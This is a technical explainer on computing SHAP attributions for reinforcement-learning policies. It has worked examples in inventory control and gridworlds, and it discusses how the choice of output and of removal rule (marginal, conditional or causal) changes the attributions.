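# SHAP Explanations of Deep Reinforcement-Learning Policies: How They Are Computed and When They Mislead

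## What a SHAP explanation of a trained policy is

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for dividing one output of a machine-learning model among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it for models that make predictions. Engineers have since applied it to policies, the trained functions that choose actions for traffic signals, cars, simulated robots and power grids. For each decision, SHAP assigns every input a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the policy's output in that situation and its average output over a set of comparison situations.

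### Policies and why they need explaining

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A state is a list of numbers called features, such as a joint angle or the stock on a shelf. The agent's policy maps the state to an action or to a probability for each available action. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of 4, −2 and 10 give a return of 4 − 1.8 + 8.1 = 10.3. A rollout is a recorded run of the policy in its environment.

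In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and nobody can tell what rule it follows by reading its weights. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this opacity as a barrier to use in healthcare, driving and finance. *Reinforcement Learning with Explainability for Traffic Signal Control* (Rizzo, Vantini and Chawla, 2019) makes the same argument about controlling traffic lights at roundabouts with complicated signal phases.

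An engineer could avoid the problem by training a policy that people can read, such as a short decision tree. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) calls such explanations intrinsic and contrasts them with post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training and leave the policy unchanged. Readable trees work for small tasks, usually those with fewer than ten inputs and a single action dimension, according to *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues). The simulated walking and swimming robots in that paper's experiments have 8 to 27 inputs and two to eight motor commands per step. A tree that imitated a policy for one of these robots well could be too large to follow, so many researchers keep the network and explain it after training.

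### The Shapley value

The arithmetic of SHAP comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might divide what they earn together. A cooperative game has a set of players *F* and a characteristic function *v*, which assigns a number *v(C)* to every subset *C* of the players, called a coalition. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described his solution as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

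*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) introduces Shapley values with the example of a parliament. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. No party can pass a motion alone, but any two can. Suppose the parties join a coalition one at a time. The first adds nothing, the second turns a defeat into a victory and so adds 1, and the third adds nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value, which is its average contribution across all six, is 2/6, or one third. Party C therefore has as much voting power as A or B, despite holding only 2 seats.

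For *n* players the general formula is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is player *i*'s marginal contribution, the change in value when *i* joins coalition *C*. The fraction in front is the share of all *n*! orders of arrival in which exactly the members of *C* arrive before *i*. The members of *C* can be ordered in |*C*|! ways, and the players who arrive after *i* can be ordered in (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! ways.

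In SHAP the players are the features. A coalition is a subset of features that the analyst treats as known, and *v(C)* is the output to expect when only those features are known. Four axioms then characterise the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole change in output between knowing nothing and knowing everything, $\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i(v)=v(F)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Linearity: the values of a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sums of the values, $\phi_i(\alpha u+\beta v)=\alpha\,\phi_i(u)+\beta\,\phi_i(v)$. If a controller follows one policy 30% of the time and another 70% of the time, a feature's value for the mixture is 0.3 times its value for the first policy plus 0.7 times its value for the second.
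- Symmetry: two features that always contribute equally get equal values, so $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$ if $v(C\cup\{i\})=v(C\cup\{j\})$ for every *C* that contains neither.
- Nullity: a feature that never changes the output gets zero, so $\phi_i(v)=0$ if $v(C\cup\{i\})=v(C)$ for every *C* without *i*.

Exactly one allocation satisfies all four conditions. Nullity is necessary because splitting $v(F)-v(\emptyset)$ equally among all the features satisfies the other three but gives an irrelevant feature the same share as a decisive one. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different set of conditions.

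Shapley values are unique only for a given characteristic function, and a trained policy does not come with one. A network that takes eight inputs has no defined output when given only five, so the analyst has to choose how to handle the three unknown inputs before the uniqueness theorem applies. Two analysts who choose differently can both satisfy every axiom and still publish different numbers for the same decision by the same policy.

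### A worked example

The usual way to supply the missing inputs is to borrow them from background data, a set of states that often comes from rollouts. The Shapley formula then yields the decomposition

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_i$$

Here *f(x)* is the policy's output in state *x*, φ₀ is its average output over the background data, and each φᵢ is the SHAP value of one feature. For controllers, Engelhardt and colleagues state that the action equals the average action plus the SHAP values of all the observations.

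A small inventory policy shows where the numbers come from. Its state has two features, the stock on hand and the stock on order (units that the supplier has yet to deliver). It orders

max(0, 10 − stock on hand − stock on order).

Inventory managers call this rule a base-stock policy. It orders enough to bring the total of the two stocks up to a fixed level, here 10 units, and orders nothing if the total is already at or above that level. The rule is a good test for SHAP because it can be understood without SHAP, so a reader can compare every attribution with the formula.

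On a day with 2 units on hand and 3 on order, the state is (2, 3) and the policy orders 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. If the background data consist of one reference state, (5, 5), the policy orders 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 there. SHAP divides this difference of 5 units between the two features. Two features give four coalitions, or sets of known features. In each coalition, a known feature keeps its value from (2, 3), and an unknown feature takes its value from (5, 5).

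| Known features | State given to the policy | Units ordered |
|---|---|---|
| none | (5, 5) | 10 − 5 − 5 = 0 |
| stock on hand | (2, 5) | 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 |
| stock on order | (5, 3) | 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 |
| both | (2, 3) | 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 |

The features can become known in two orders. If stock on hand comes first, the order quantity rises from 0 to 3, and stock on order then raises it from 3 to 5; the contributions are 3 and 2. If stock on order comes first, the quantity rises from 0 to 2, and stock on hand then raises it from 2 to 5; the contributions are again 3 for stock on hand and 2 for stock on order. With two features the formula gives each order a weight of one half:

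- stock on hand: ½ × (3 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 2) = 3
- stock on order: ½ × (2 − 0) + ½ × (5 − 3) = 2

The decomposition is 5 = 0 + 3 + 2. Both orders give the same contributions because none of the four calculations falls below zero, so the max(0, …) in the rule has no effect and the policy behaves as a linear function. For linear models, Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut: multiply the feature's weight by its value minus its average. Each stock has a weight of −1, so the contributions are −1 × (2 − 5) = 3 and −1 × (3 − 5) = 2.

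This policy responds equally to stock on hand and stock on order, since one more unit of either lowers the order by one. Stock on hand gets the larger SHAP value only because it is 3 units below its reference value, while stock on order is 2 below, so the larger value does not show that the policy gives stock on hand more weight. A SHAP value applies to one decision and one comparison, and it depends on both how strongly the policy responds to a feature and how unusual the feature's current value is.

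With several background states, φ₀ is the average of the policy's outputs at those states, which can differ from its output at the average state. If the background states are (0, 0) and (10, 10), the policy orders 10 in the first and 0 in the second, so φ₀ is 5. At their average, (5, 5), the policy orders 0.

### How the method reached reinforcement learning

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and it became central to cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). Statisticians and computer scientists had already used it to explain predictions when Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017. Their paper unified six existing explanation methods under one additive form and came with software. Rizzo and colleagues applied SHAP to a traffic-signal policy with discrete actions in 2019, and Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering applied it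 to a driving policy in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (2021). Beechey and colleagues list eleven such applications between 2019 and 2022 and criticize them for working domain by domain without a theory of what SHAP values mean for an agent. They first presented their own theory at a conference in 2023.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution matches how the policy computes or changes its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Their paper is about language software, but the same distinction applies to policies. Suppose an explanation of a 5-unit order attributes all 5 units to stock on hand and 0 to stock on order. The attributions add up to the order, and a shop manager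 who looks at the shelves every day but never sees the supplier's paperwork might well find them convincing. Yet the zero is false, because the policy would have ordered 3 units instead of 5 if 5 units had been on order instead of 3.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when a program predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They also conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They cite the original SHAP paper, among others, for blurring plausibility and faithfulness. In that paper, Lundberg and Lee supported their method partly with user studies of its agreement with human intuition, which is evidence of plausibility.

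An explanation can be useful without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions. An engineer might instead use an explanation to repair a faulty agent. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how well explanation methods help with such repairs. An AI coding agent would receive a deliberately broken policy and one explanation method, try to repair the policy, and be scored on how well the repaired policy performs. Rachum and colleagues have published the design but no results yet.

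One of their planned faults shows why a faithful attribution may not help much. An agent collects treasure on a grid, and its designers have set the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99, so it collects small treasures nearby and ignores large ones farther away. SHAP values could correctly attribute the agent's last move to its position. The engineer would still have to work out that the fault was in the training settings, which are not features of the state.

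Calling a SHAP explanation of a neural network "faithful" can mean that it reflects how the output changes with the inputs, or that it reflects the network's internal computation. SHAP values can be faithful in the first sense, but they are not evidence about the internal computation. If an analyst fills in unknown features from fixed background data, exact SHAP values depend only on the policy's outputs. Two networks that return the same action in every possible state then get identical SHAP values, even if their layers compute it differently. Beechey and colleagues similarly warn that Shapley values reveal neither causal mechanisms nor an agent's internal reasoning.

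Jacovi and Goldberg argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so there will always be an input on which the two disagree. An engineer needs to know whether the attributions are faithful enough for a particular policy in the states it actually encounters. The four axioms don't establish this, so the engineer has to run experiments, such as holding one feature constant while the policy runs and recording how the return changes.

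### The choices behind the numbers

Several decisions came before the first subtraction in the inventory example, and an analyst who explains a neural-network policy has to make the same ones:

- Which output to explain. The example used the number of units ordered. The probability of one action, a network's estimate of the return, or the return itself would also do, and each answers a different question.
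- How to fill in the unknown features. The example copied them from the reference state without regard to the known ones (marginal removal). An analyst can instead draw them from states consistent with the known values (conditional removal), or work out what they would be if someone had set the known values by intervention (causal removal).
- Which background states to use, and how many. The example had one. Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes, which gave them 10,000 states for each simulated robot, and then cut these down to 1,000 or fewer.
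- How to estimate the values. Two features make four coalitions. The 27 features of a simulated four-legged robot make more than 134 million for every state explained, so analysts rely on approximations such as KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions.
- How to report interactions, the cases in which one feature's effect depends on another's value. A plain SHAP explanation folds them into one number per feature.
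- Which decisions to explain and how to combine them. The example covered a single day. A ranking of features for the whole policy usually rests on global importance, the mean absolute SHAP value of each feature over many states.

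## Choosing the output to explain: action, value estimate or return

SHAP divides one number among the features, and an analyst can take several numbers from a trained agent. When a driving agent turns right at a junction, its policy gives a probability for turning right, a second network may estimate the future return, and the agent then collects an actual return. The same feature in the same state can have a positive SHAP value for the probability, a negative value for the estimate and zero for the actual return.

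In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) worked out what each of these attributions means. They call their framework SVERL. In the 2025 extension, Beechey and colleagues name three targets: behaviour (what the agent does), outcomes (the return it obtains) and predictions (estimates of that return). Of the eleven earlier applications they list, seven explained the chosen action, one explained action probabilities, three explained a value estimate and none explained the return.

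For unknown features, Beechey and colleagues use conditional removal and weight each state by how often the policy visits it.

### Actions and their probabilities

A policy for continuous control often draws its action from a bell curve of fixed width, and the network computes only the mean action. Beechey and colleagues take this mean as the output to explain. Its SHAP values have the same units as the action, so in the inventory example they were 3 and 2 units of stock.

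A policy with several action dimensions needs a separate set of SHAP values for each one. A robot with 27 inputs and eight motor commands has 8 × 27 = 216 SHAP values in every state. Adding them across dimensions is risky because a joint angle can raise the command to one motor and lower the command to another, so its SHAP values can cancel out. The dimensions may also have different units, as steering and acceleration do in a car. Some networks compute both the mean and the width of the bell curve from which an action is drawn, and SHAP values for the mean leave out any effect that a feature has on the width.

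Discrete actions need more care because SHAP values computed from action labels depend on how the actions are numbered. Suppose a driving policy's actions are numbered 0 for left, 1 for straight on and 2 for right, and the policy turns left in half of the background states and right in the other half. The average label is 1, which stands for straight on, an action the policy never takes. If straight on were 0 and left were 1, the average would be 1.5, which matches no action. In a state where the policy turns right, the SHAP values would add up to 2 − 1 = 1 under the first numbering and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 under the second, although the policy is the same.

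Probabilities avoid this problem because their averages are also probabilities. For a deterministic policy, the average probability of an action is the share of background states in which the policy chooses it. Each action then has its own set of SHAP values. *ReShap* (2026), a method for settings with many features and several actions, likewise divides the policy's output among the features.

In one example from Beechey and colleagues, an agent moves clockwise around four squares and spends a quarter of its time in each. It observes the number and colour of its square. Squares 3 and 4 are both green. The agent moves North from square 3 and West from square 4. It is now in square 3.

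| Known features | Probability of North | Probability of West |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| colour (green) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| number (3) | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |

For North, the SHAP values are:

- number: ½ × (1 − 0.25) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.625
- colour: ½ × (0.5 − 0.25) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.125

For West, the number has a SHAP value of −0.375 and the colour again has 0.125. Knowing that the square is green therefore raises the probability of the correct action and of an incorrect one by the same amount. An analyst who looked only at the chosen action would miss this. The colour's values for East and South are −0.125 each, so its four values add up to zero. The same is true of every feature, because the action probabilities always add up to 1.

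### The value network's estimate

Many training methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate returns. The state-value function *V(s)* is the expected return from state *s*, and the action-value function *Q(s, a)* is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in *s* and then follows its policy. An asterisk, as in *V\** or *Q\**, marks the values for an optimal policy.

The three earlier applications that explained a value estimate were in traffic-signal control and emergency power-grid control. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also computed its feature attributions from the critic.

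Beechey and colleagues use a small example, Gridworld-A, to show why such attributions do not explain behaviour. The grid is two squares wide and three high. States 1 and 2 form the bottom row (y = 1), states 3 and 4 the middle row (y = 2), and both squares in the top row are goals. Every move subtracts 1 point and reaching a goal adds 10, without discounting. The agent starts in the bottom row, and its best action is always North. The value of going North is 10 − 2 = 8 in the bottom row and 10 − 1 = 9 in the middle row.

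The agent is in state 1, where x = 1 and y = 1:

| Known features | States the agent could be in | Average *Q\** for North | Return the agent collects from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 8.5 | 8 |
| x | 1, 3 | 8.5 | 8 |
| y | 1, 2 | 8 | 8 |
| both | 1 | 8 | 8 |

For the value estimate, y has a SHAP value of ½ × (8 − 8.5) + ½ × (8 − 8.5) = −0.5, and x has zero. The −0.5 correctly explains the estimate, because an agent in the bottom row is farther from the goal than average and so has a lower predicted return than average. But observing y does not affect what the agent does. It goes North and collects 8 points whether or not it knows its coordinates.

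In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a SHAP explanation of the optimal value function *V\** can miss the features that determine the action. Suppose an optimal agent plays X against an opponent who never makes a mistake, with a reward of −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Every game between them ends in a draw, so *V\** is zero in every position. The averages that SHAP compares are therefore also zero, and each of the nine squares has a SHAP value of zero. This is true even when the opponent has two noughts in a line and the agent must block or lose. The attributions do not distinguish the two noughts that make the block necessary from an irrelevant empty square.

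These examples are extreme, because the policy is constant in Gridworld-A and the value function is constant in tic-tac-toe. Beechey and colleagues acknowledge that few tasks have either property. They therefore also compared attributions of the value function and the return on a random 10 × 10 grid with 20 blocked squares, and found persistent differences across its states.

Attributions of the value estimate can still match behaviour. In a dice game from the 2025 paper by Beechey and colleagues, the agent may re-roll either die, both or neither. After each choice the game ends with probability one half, and the agent wins 1 point if the dice then total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6 showing, the 3 has a SHAP value of −0.22 for the predicted return and the 6 has +0.23. Across all 36 combinations, a die has a negative SHAP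 value exactly when the policy re-rolls it. This happens because, under the rules of this game, a low die both reduces the expected return and is worth re-rolling. In Gridworld-A, by contrast, a negative SHAP value for y gives the agent no reason to act differently.

### The return under partial information

To find out how much a feature matters for the return, an analyst has to let the agent act without it. Beechey and colleagues define the outcome game for this purpose. Its characteristic function is

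$$v_s(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_C}\left[G_t\mid S_t=s\right],\qquad \mu_C(a\mid s_t)=\begin{cases}\pi_C(a\mid s) & \text{if } s_t=s\\ \pi(a\mid s_t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *G_t* is the return from step *t* onwards, π is the original policy, and π_C gives the average action probabilities when the agent knows only the features in *C*. The agent uses π_C whenever it is in the explained state *s*, and π, with full information, in every other state. This requires calculating the expected return, or estimating it from rollouts, for every coalition *C*.

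A five-state gridworld illustrates the procedure. The agent starts in state 1 or in state 2, which is east of state 1. The best action is East in state 1 and North in every other state, and three moves North from state 2 lead to the goal. The rewards are the same as in Gridworld-A, so the return from state 2 is 7. If the agent tries to move North from state 1, the move fails and the agent loses 1 point and stays in state 1.

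| Known features in state 1 | Probability of East | Average number of attempts | Return from state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/7 | 7 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
| y | 1/3 | 3 | 7 − 3 = 4 |
| x | 1 | 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 7 − 1 = 6 |

The SHAP values are ½ × (6 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 4) = 4 for x and ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (6 − 6) = 2 for y. In state 2, the value for y is about −0.17. An agent that knows only its row could be in state 1 or state 2, so the probability of the correct move, North, falls from 6/7 to 2/3. More information can make a policy perform worse if the information makes a wrong action more likely.

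The outcome game gives the expected results in the earlier examples. In Gridworld-A, both coordinates have a value of zero in every state. In tic-tac-toe, the opponent's two noughts have the highest values, because an agent that cannot see them may fail to block.

#### One junction, three answers

The action, value estimate and return differ for a car that follows road signs showing the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn loses 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Turning left at the first junction would have led to the destination by an equally short route.

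These are the three characteristic functions at the first junction:

| Known features | Probability of turning right | Return obtained | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| direction | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| distance | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| both | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| **SHAP value of each feature** | **+0.25** | **0** | **−0.25** |

The sign makes the car turn right but has no effect on the return. It lowers the predicted return because it identifies the junction that is farther from the destination. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. With no information, the car turns the wrong way half the time, and its expected return falls from 9 to 4. Direction and distance then each have a SHAP value of 2.5 for the return.

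The signs can also differ when a feature is useful to the agent. In a small version of the game Mastermind, the secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent loses 1 point for every wrong guess. It guesses AA and learns that exactly one letter is correct. This clue has a positive value for the next guess and for the return, because it rules out two of the four codes, but a negative value for the predicted return, because two codes remain, whereas a clue of zero correct letters would have left only one.

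#### Why action probabilities are a poor substitute for the return

Beechey and colleagues found in 2023 that a feature's contribution to the probability of the best action can misrepresent its contribution to the return. In one state of their Gridworld-C, x contributes more than y to the probability of the best action, but both contribute equally to the return because knowing x also makes the worst action more likely.

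Attributions for the return and for the action probabilities are useful together. In a Minesweeper game on a 4 × 4 board, two unopened squares that hid mines had negative attributions for the return. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened made the agent more likely to open it. They tested this by attributing the probability of opening each square, and the attributions for unopened squares were positive, as they had suspected.

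Such checks matter because people easily find reasons for numbers, even wrong ones. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that a taxi's y coordinate contributed more to the return than its x coordinate, and explained that an agent that knew x but not y might try to pick up a passenger in the wrong place and be penalized. In 2025 Beechey and colleagues disclosed that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They traced the mistaken interpretation to looking at only some of the coalitions.

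#### What the outcome game leaves out

The definition isolates one decision, so it omits the effect of lacking a feature in other states. For example, in state (2, 3) the inventory policy should order 5 units. If the stock on hand is hidden and replaced by the reference value of 5, the policy orders 10 − 5 − 3 = 2. The next day it has full information again and orders the missing 3 units on top of its normal order. The outcome game therefore counts only the cost of a one-day delay. A broken sensor that always read 5 would do far more damage, because the policy would keep 5 units on order whether the shelf was empty or full.

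The restriction is even tighter in tasks with continuous features, because the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the game in effect changes a single action. Many control policies correct a single bad action within a few steps, so the SHAP values for a sensor can be close to zero even when that sensor is essential to the agent.

The 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues also defines a global version, which removes features in every state and averages the SHAP values over the states the agent visits. For a gridworld with the same best actions as the five-state example, the global values are 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y. Beechey and colleagues suggest using the global version to decide which parts of a road system to improve for autonomous cars.

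Both versions measure how useful a feature is as information. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can be central to how the environment works and still have zero importance if it does not help the agent to decide. In Gridworld-A, for example, the y coordinate determines whether the return is 8 or 9, but its SHAP value for the return is zero.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. Rachum and colleagues put the limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, and *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops approximations for larger problems.

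### Why this action and not that one

People who ask why an agent did something usually have an alternative in mind. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn that caught fire. Saying it burned "because it had oxygen in it" is true but useless, since the neighbouring barns also had oxygen and did not burn. A contrastive explanation would identify why this barn burned and the others did not.

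For a policy with discrete actions, Rachum and colleagues express the contrast as the probability of the chosen action minus the probability of the alternative. The linearity axiom makes this easy to attribute: subtract one set of SHAP values from the other. In the green square 3, the values for North rather than West are:

- number: 0.625 − (−0.375) = 1
- colour: 0.125 − 0.125 = 0

The number accounts for the whole preference for North over West. The colour had a positive value when North was explained on its own, but it raises the probability of West just as much, so it does not help explain the preference.

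Rachum and colleagues also propose explaining patterns of behavior that span many decisions. Tailgating, for instance, could be measured as the average probability that a driving policy does not slow down across a fixed set of situations with a vehicle close ahead. They have not yet implemented this for SHAP values.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to value estimates. Their Counterfactual Shapley Values attribute the difference

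$$\Delta Q(s,a^*,a)=Q(s,a^*)-Q(s,a)$$

between the best action *a\** and an alternative *a*, or the average of this difference over the alternatives. A variant compares the values of the states to which the two actions lead.

They used this variant in GridWorld-1, where moving right is best in every square. From the top left corner, moving right leads to a state worth 11 points, of which SHAP attributes 3.2 to the row and 7.8 to the column. Moving up leaves the agent in the corner, a state worth 9 points, of which 3.2 are attributed to the row and 5.8 to the column. The 2-point advantage of moving right over moving up is therefore attributed entirely to the column (7.8 − 5.8 = 2) and not to the row (3.2 − 3.2 = 0). Averaged over all three alternatives to moving right, the attributions are −0.4 for the row and 2.4 for the column.

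In Gridworld-A, too, the result depends on which action North is compared with. Going North is worth exactly 1 point more than going East in every state. Because this difference is constant, both coordinates get an attribution of zero, and the misleading −0.5 for y disappears. But going North is worth 1 point more than going South in the bottom row, where a move South runs into the edge, and 2 points more in the middle row, where a move South takes the agent backwards. With this contrast, y in state 1 gets −0.5 again. The return does not depend on knowing y in either case, so a contrast between value estimates cannot replace the outcome game.

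There are two more reasons to be cautious about the numbers Shi and colleagues report. First, they train a separate policy for each subset of features, so their attributions partly describe agents other than the one under study. Beechey and colleagues object to retraining because a new policy solves a different problem and may act quite differently from how the original would with features missing. Second, the results for a simulated taxi are puzzling. In one state where the best action is to drop off the passenger, the average contributions of the four features are −1.3, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.2, which add up to about −1.5. If the value with no known features is zero, as Shi and colleagues assume in their definitions, the sum should equal the average advantage of the best action, which cannot be negative.

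### Matching the output to the question

| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| Why was this motor command or order quantity higher than usual? | The mean action, separately for each action dimension |
| Why was the agent likely to take this action? | The probability of that action |
| Why did the agent prefer this action to another? | The difference between their probabilities |
| Why does the critic predict a high or low return here? | The value estimate |
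| Why does the critic rate one action above another? | The difference between their action values |
| How much does the return depend on knowing a feature at this one decision? | The return with partial information in this state only |
| How much does the return depend on observing a feature throughout? | The return with partial information in every state |

An engineer investigating a wrong turn would start by explaining the action probabilities. To decide whether a sensor is worth its price, the engineer would need to explain the return when the agent has only partial information in every state, because a sensor can change many actions without increasing the return.

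## Replacing the features treated as unknown: marginal, conditional and causal rules

A policy cannot run on part of a state, so an analyst needs a rule for filling in the unknown features. The three main rules are marginal, conditional and causal removal. In the formulas below, *f* is the policy's output, *x* is the state being explained, *C* is the set of known features, $\bar C$ is the set of unknown features, and *X* is a state drawn at random from the background data.

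Marginal removal keeps the known values and copies the unknown ones from a random background state, whether or not they fit together:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_C,X_{\bar C})\right]$$

Conditional removal averages the output over only those states that agree with *x* on the known features:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_C=x_C\right]$$

Causal removal averages over the states that would arise if someone set the known features to their values in *x*:

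$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid do(X_C=x_C)\right]$$

The *do* notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference and distinguishes setting a variable to a value from observing that value. A low barometer reading suggests that rain is coming, but pushing the needle down does not cause it.

Marginal and conditional removal agree when the features are independent, because the known values carry no information about the unknown ones. When the features are dependent, marginal removal ignores the dependence between known and unknown features but preserves the dependence among the unknown ones, because it copies them all from the same background state.

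Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional formula. Because conditional averages are hard to compute, they assumed independent features and used the marginal formula as an approximation. KernelSHAP therefore averages the output over *K* background states, as Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019):

$$v(C)\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}f\left(x_C,x^{k}_{\bar C}\right)$$

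In 2023, Beechey and colleagues reported that the SHAP software package offered only approximations that assume the features are independent, so earlier applications to reinforcement learning had made that assumption too, usually without stating it. A paper that shows SHAP values for a policy without naming a removal rule has probably used the marginal one.

The names in the literature are confusing, so it is safer to identify the rule from its formula. "Interventional" SHAP values are usually marginal, although the word suggests a causal rule. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, even though the common tools default to the marginal one.

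### One state, two answers

Suppose the recorded rollouts of the inventory policy contain only the states (2, 6) and (6, 2), equally often, where the first number is the units on hand and the second is the units on order. The policy orders 10 − 8 = 2 units in both states, so the average order φ₀ is also 2. When we explain the order in state (2, 6), the two SHAP values must add up to zero under any rule, because that order equals the average.

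| Known features | Marginal: states given to the policy | Average order | Conditional: matching states | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 6) and (6, 2) | 2 | (2, 6) and (6, 2) | 2 |
| stock on hand | (2, 6) and (2, 2) | (2 + 6)/2 = 4 | (2, 6) | 2 |
| stock on order | (2, 6) and (6, 6) | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | (2, 6) | 2 |
| both | (2, 6) | 2 | (2, 6) | 2 |

Marginal removal gives these SHAP values:

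- stock on hand: ½ × (4 − 2) + ½ × (2 − 1) = +1.5
- stock on order: ½ × (1 − 2) + ½ × (2 − 4) = −1.5

Conditional removal gives zero for both, because every entry in its last column is 2.

The marginal values correctly describe the ordering rule. Low stock on the shelf raises the order, a large quantity on order lowers it, and in this state the two effects cancel. The values also indicate how a faulty sensor would change the order. If the true state were (6, 2) and the shelf sensor read 2 instead of 6, the policy would order 6 units instead of 2.

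The conditional values correctly describe what the policy did during the rollouts. It ordered 2 units every time, so knowing either stock level does not help predict the order. A reader would be wrong to conclude from the zeros that the policy ignores its inputs, or from the +1.5 that the low shelf made this order larger than usual.

The marginal calculation used two states that are absent from the rollouts, (2, 2) and (6, 6). Such states are called off-manifold because they lie outside the set of realistic states, which is pictured as a surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible combinations. Here the manifold is the line on which the two stocks add up to 8.

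The marginal values in fact depend only on what the policy does off the manifold. If a policy orders 2 units in both recorded states, *a* units in state (2, 2) and *b* units in state (6, 6), the SHAP value of stock on hand is

$$\phi_{\text{hand}}=\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{2+a}{2}-2\right)+\tfrac12\left(2-\tfrac{2+b}{2}\right)=\frac{a-b}{4}$$

For the base-stock policy, *a* is 6 and *b* is 0, which gives 1.5. An absurd policy could instead order max(0, stock on hand + stock on order − 6), so it buys more when the shop already has plenty. It also orders 2 units in both recorded states, but it orders 0 in (2, 2) and 6 in (6, 6). Its marginal SHAP values are −1.5 for stock on hand and +1.5 for stock on order, the reverse of the base-stock policy's. The conditional values are zero for both policies.

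### Why a controller makes its own features dependent

Dependent features are common in any data set, but a policy adds more dependence because its actions influence the states it sees next. Each morning the base-stock policy brings the total of the two stocks up to 10. If customers then buy *D* units, the total next morning, before the policy orders, is 10 − *D*. A delivery moves units from "on order" to "on hand" without changing the total. With a steady demand of 2 units a day, this total is always 8, so each stock can be calculated from the other.

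The two recorded states fit this pattern. If a lorry comes every third day, the morning states are (6, 2), (4, 4), (2, 6) and then (6, 2) again. A log kept only on the day of a delivery and the day after contains just (2, 6) and (6, 2).

The dependence comes from the policy as well as from the shop. If the base-stock level were 14 instead of 10, the total each morning would be 12, and (6, 6) would be an ordinary state. Varying demand would weaken this dependence but not remove it. With a base-stock level of 10 and demand ranging from 0 to 4 units, the total would range from 6 to 10, so neither (2, 2) nor (6, 6) would occur.

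Some combinations of feature values are also rare in physical control tasks. A policy that balances a pole corrects a lean early, so its rollouts contain few states in which the pole leans far to the right and is falling quickly to the right. Geometry also limits the combinations, since a robot's joint angles largely determine where its gripper is.

In the road-sign example from Beechey and colleagues, each feature completely determines the other, because the car meets only two junctions and their signs differ in both direction and distance. Conditional removal therefore gives both features the same value, +0.25, for turning right at the first junction. If the car uses only the direction, marginal removal gives +0.5 to direction and zero to distance.

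Retraining a policy can change its conditional SHAP values in a state even if its action there stays the same, because the new policy visits different states. Marginal values also depend on the background states, but not on which feature values occur together with the known ones.

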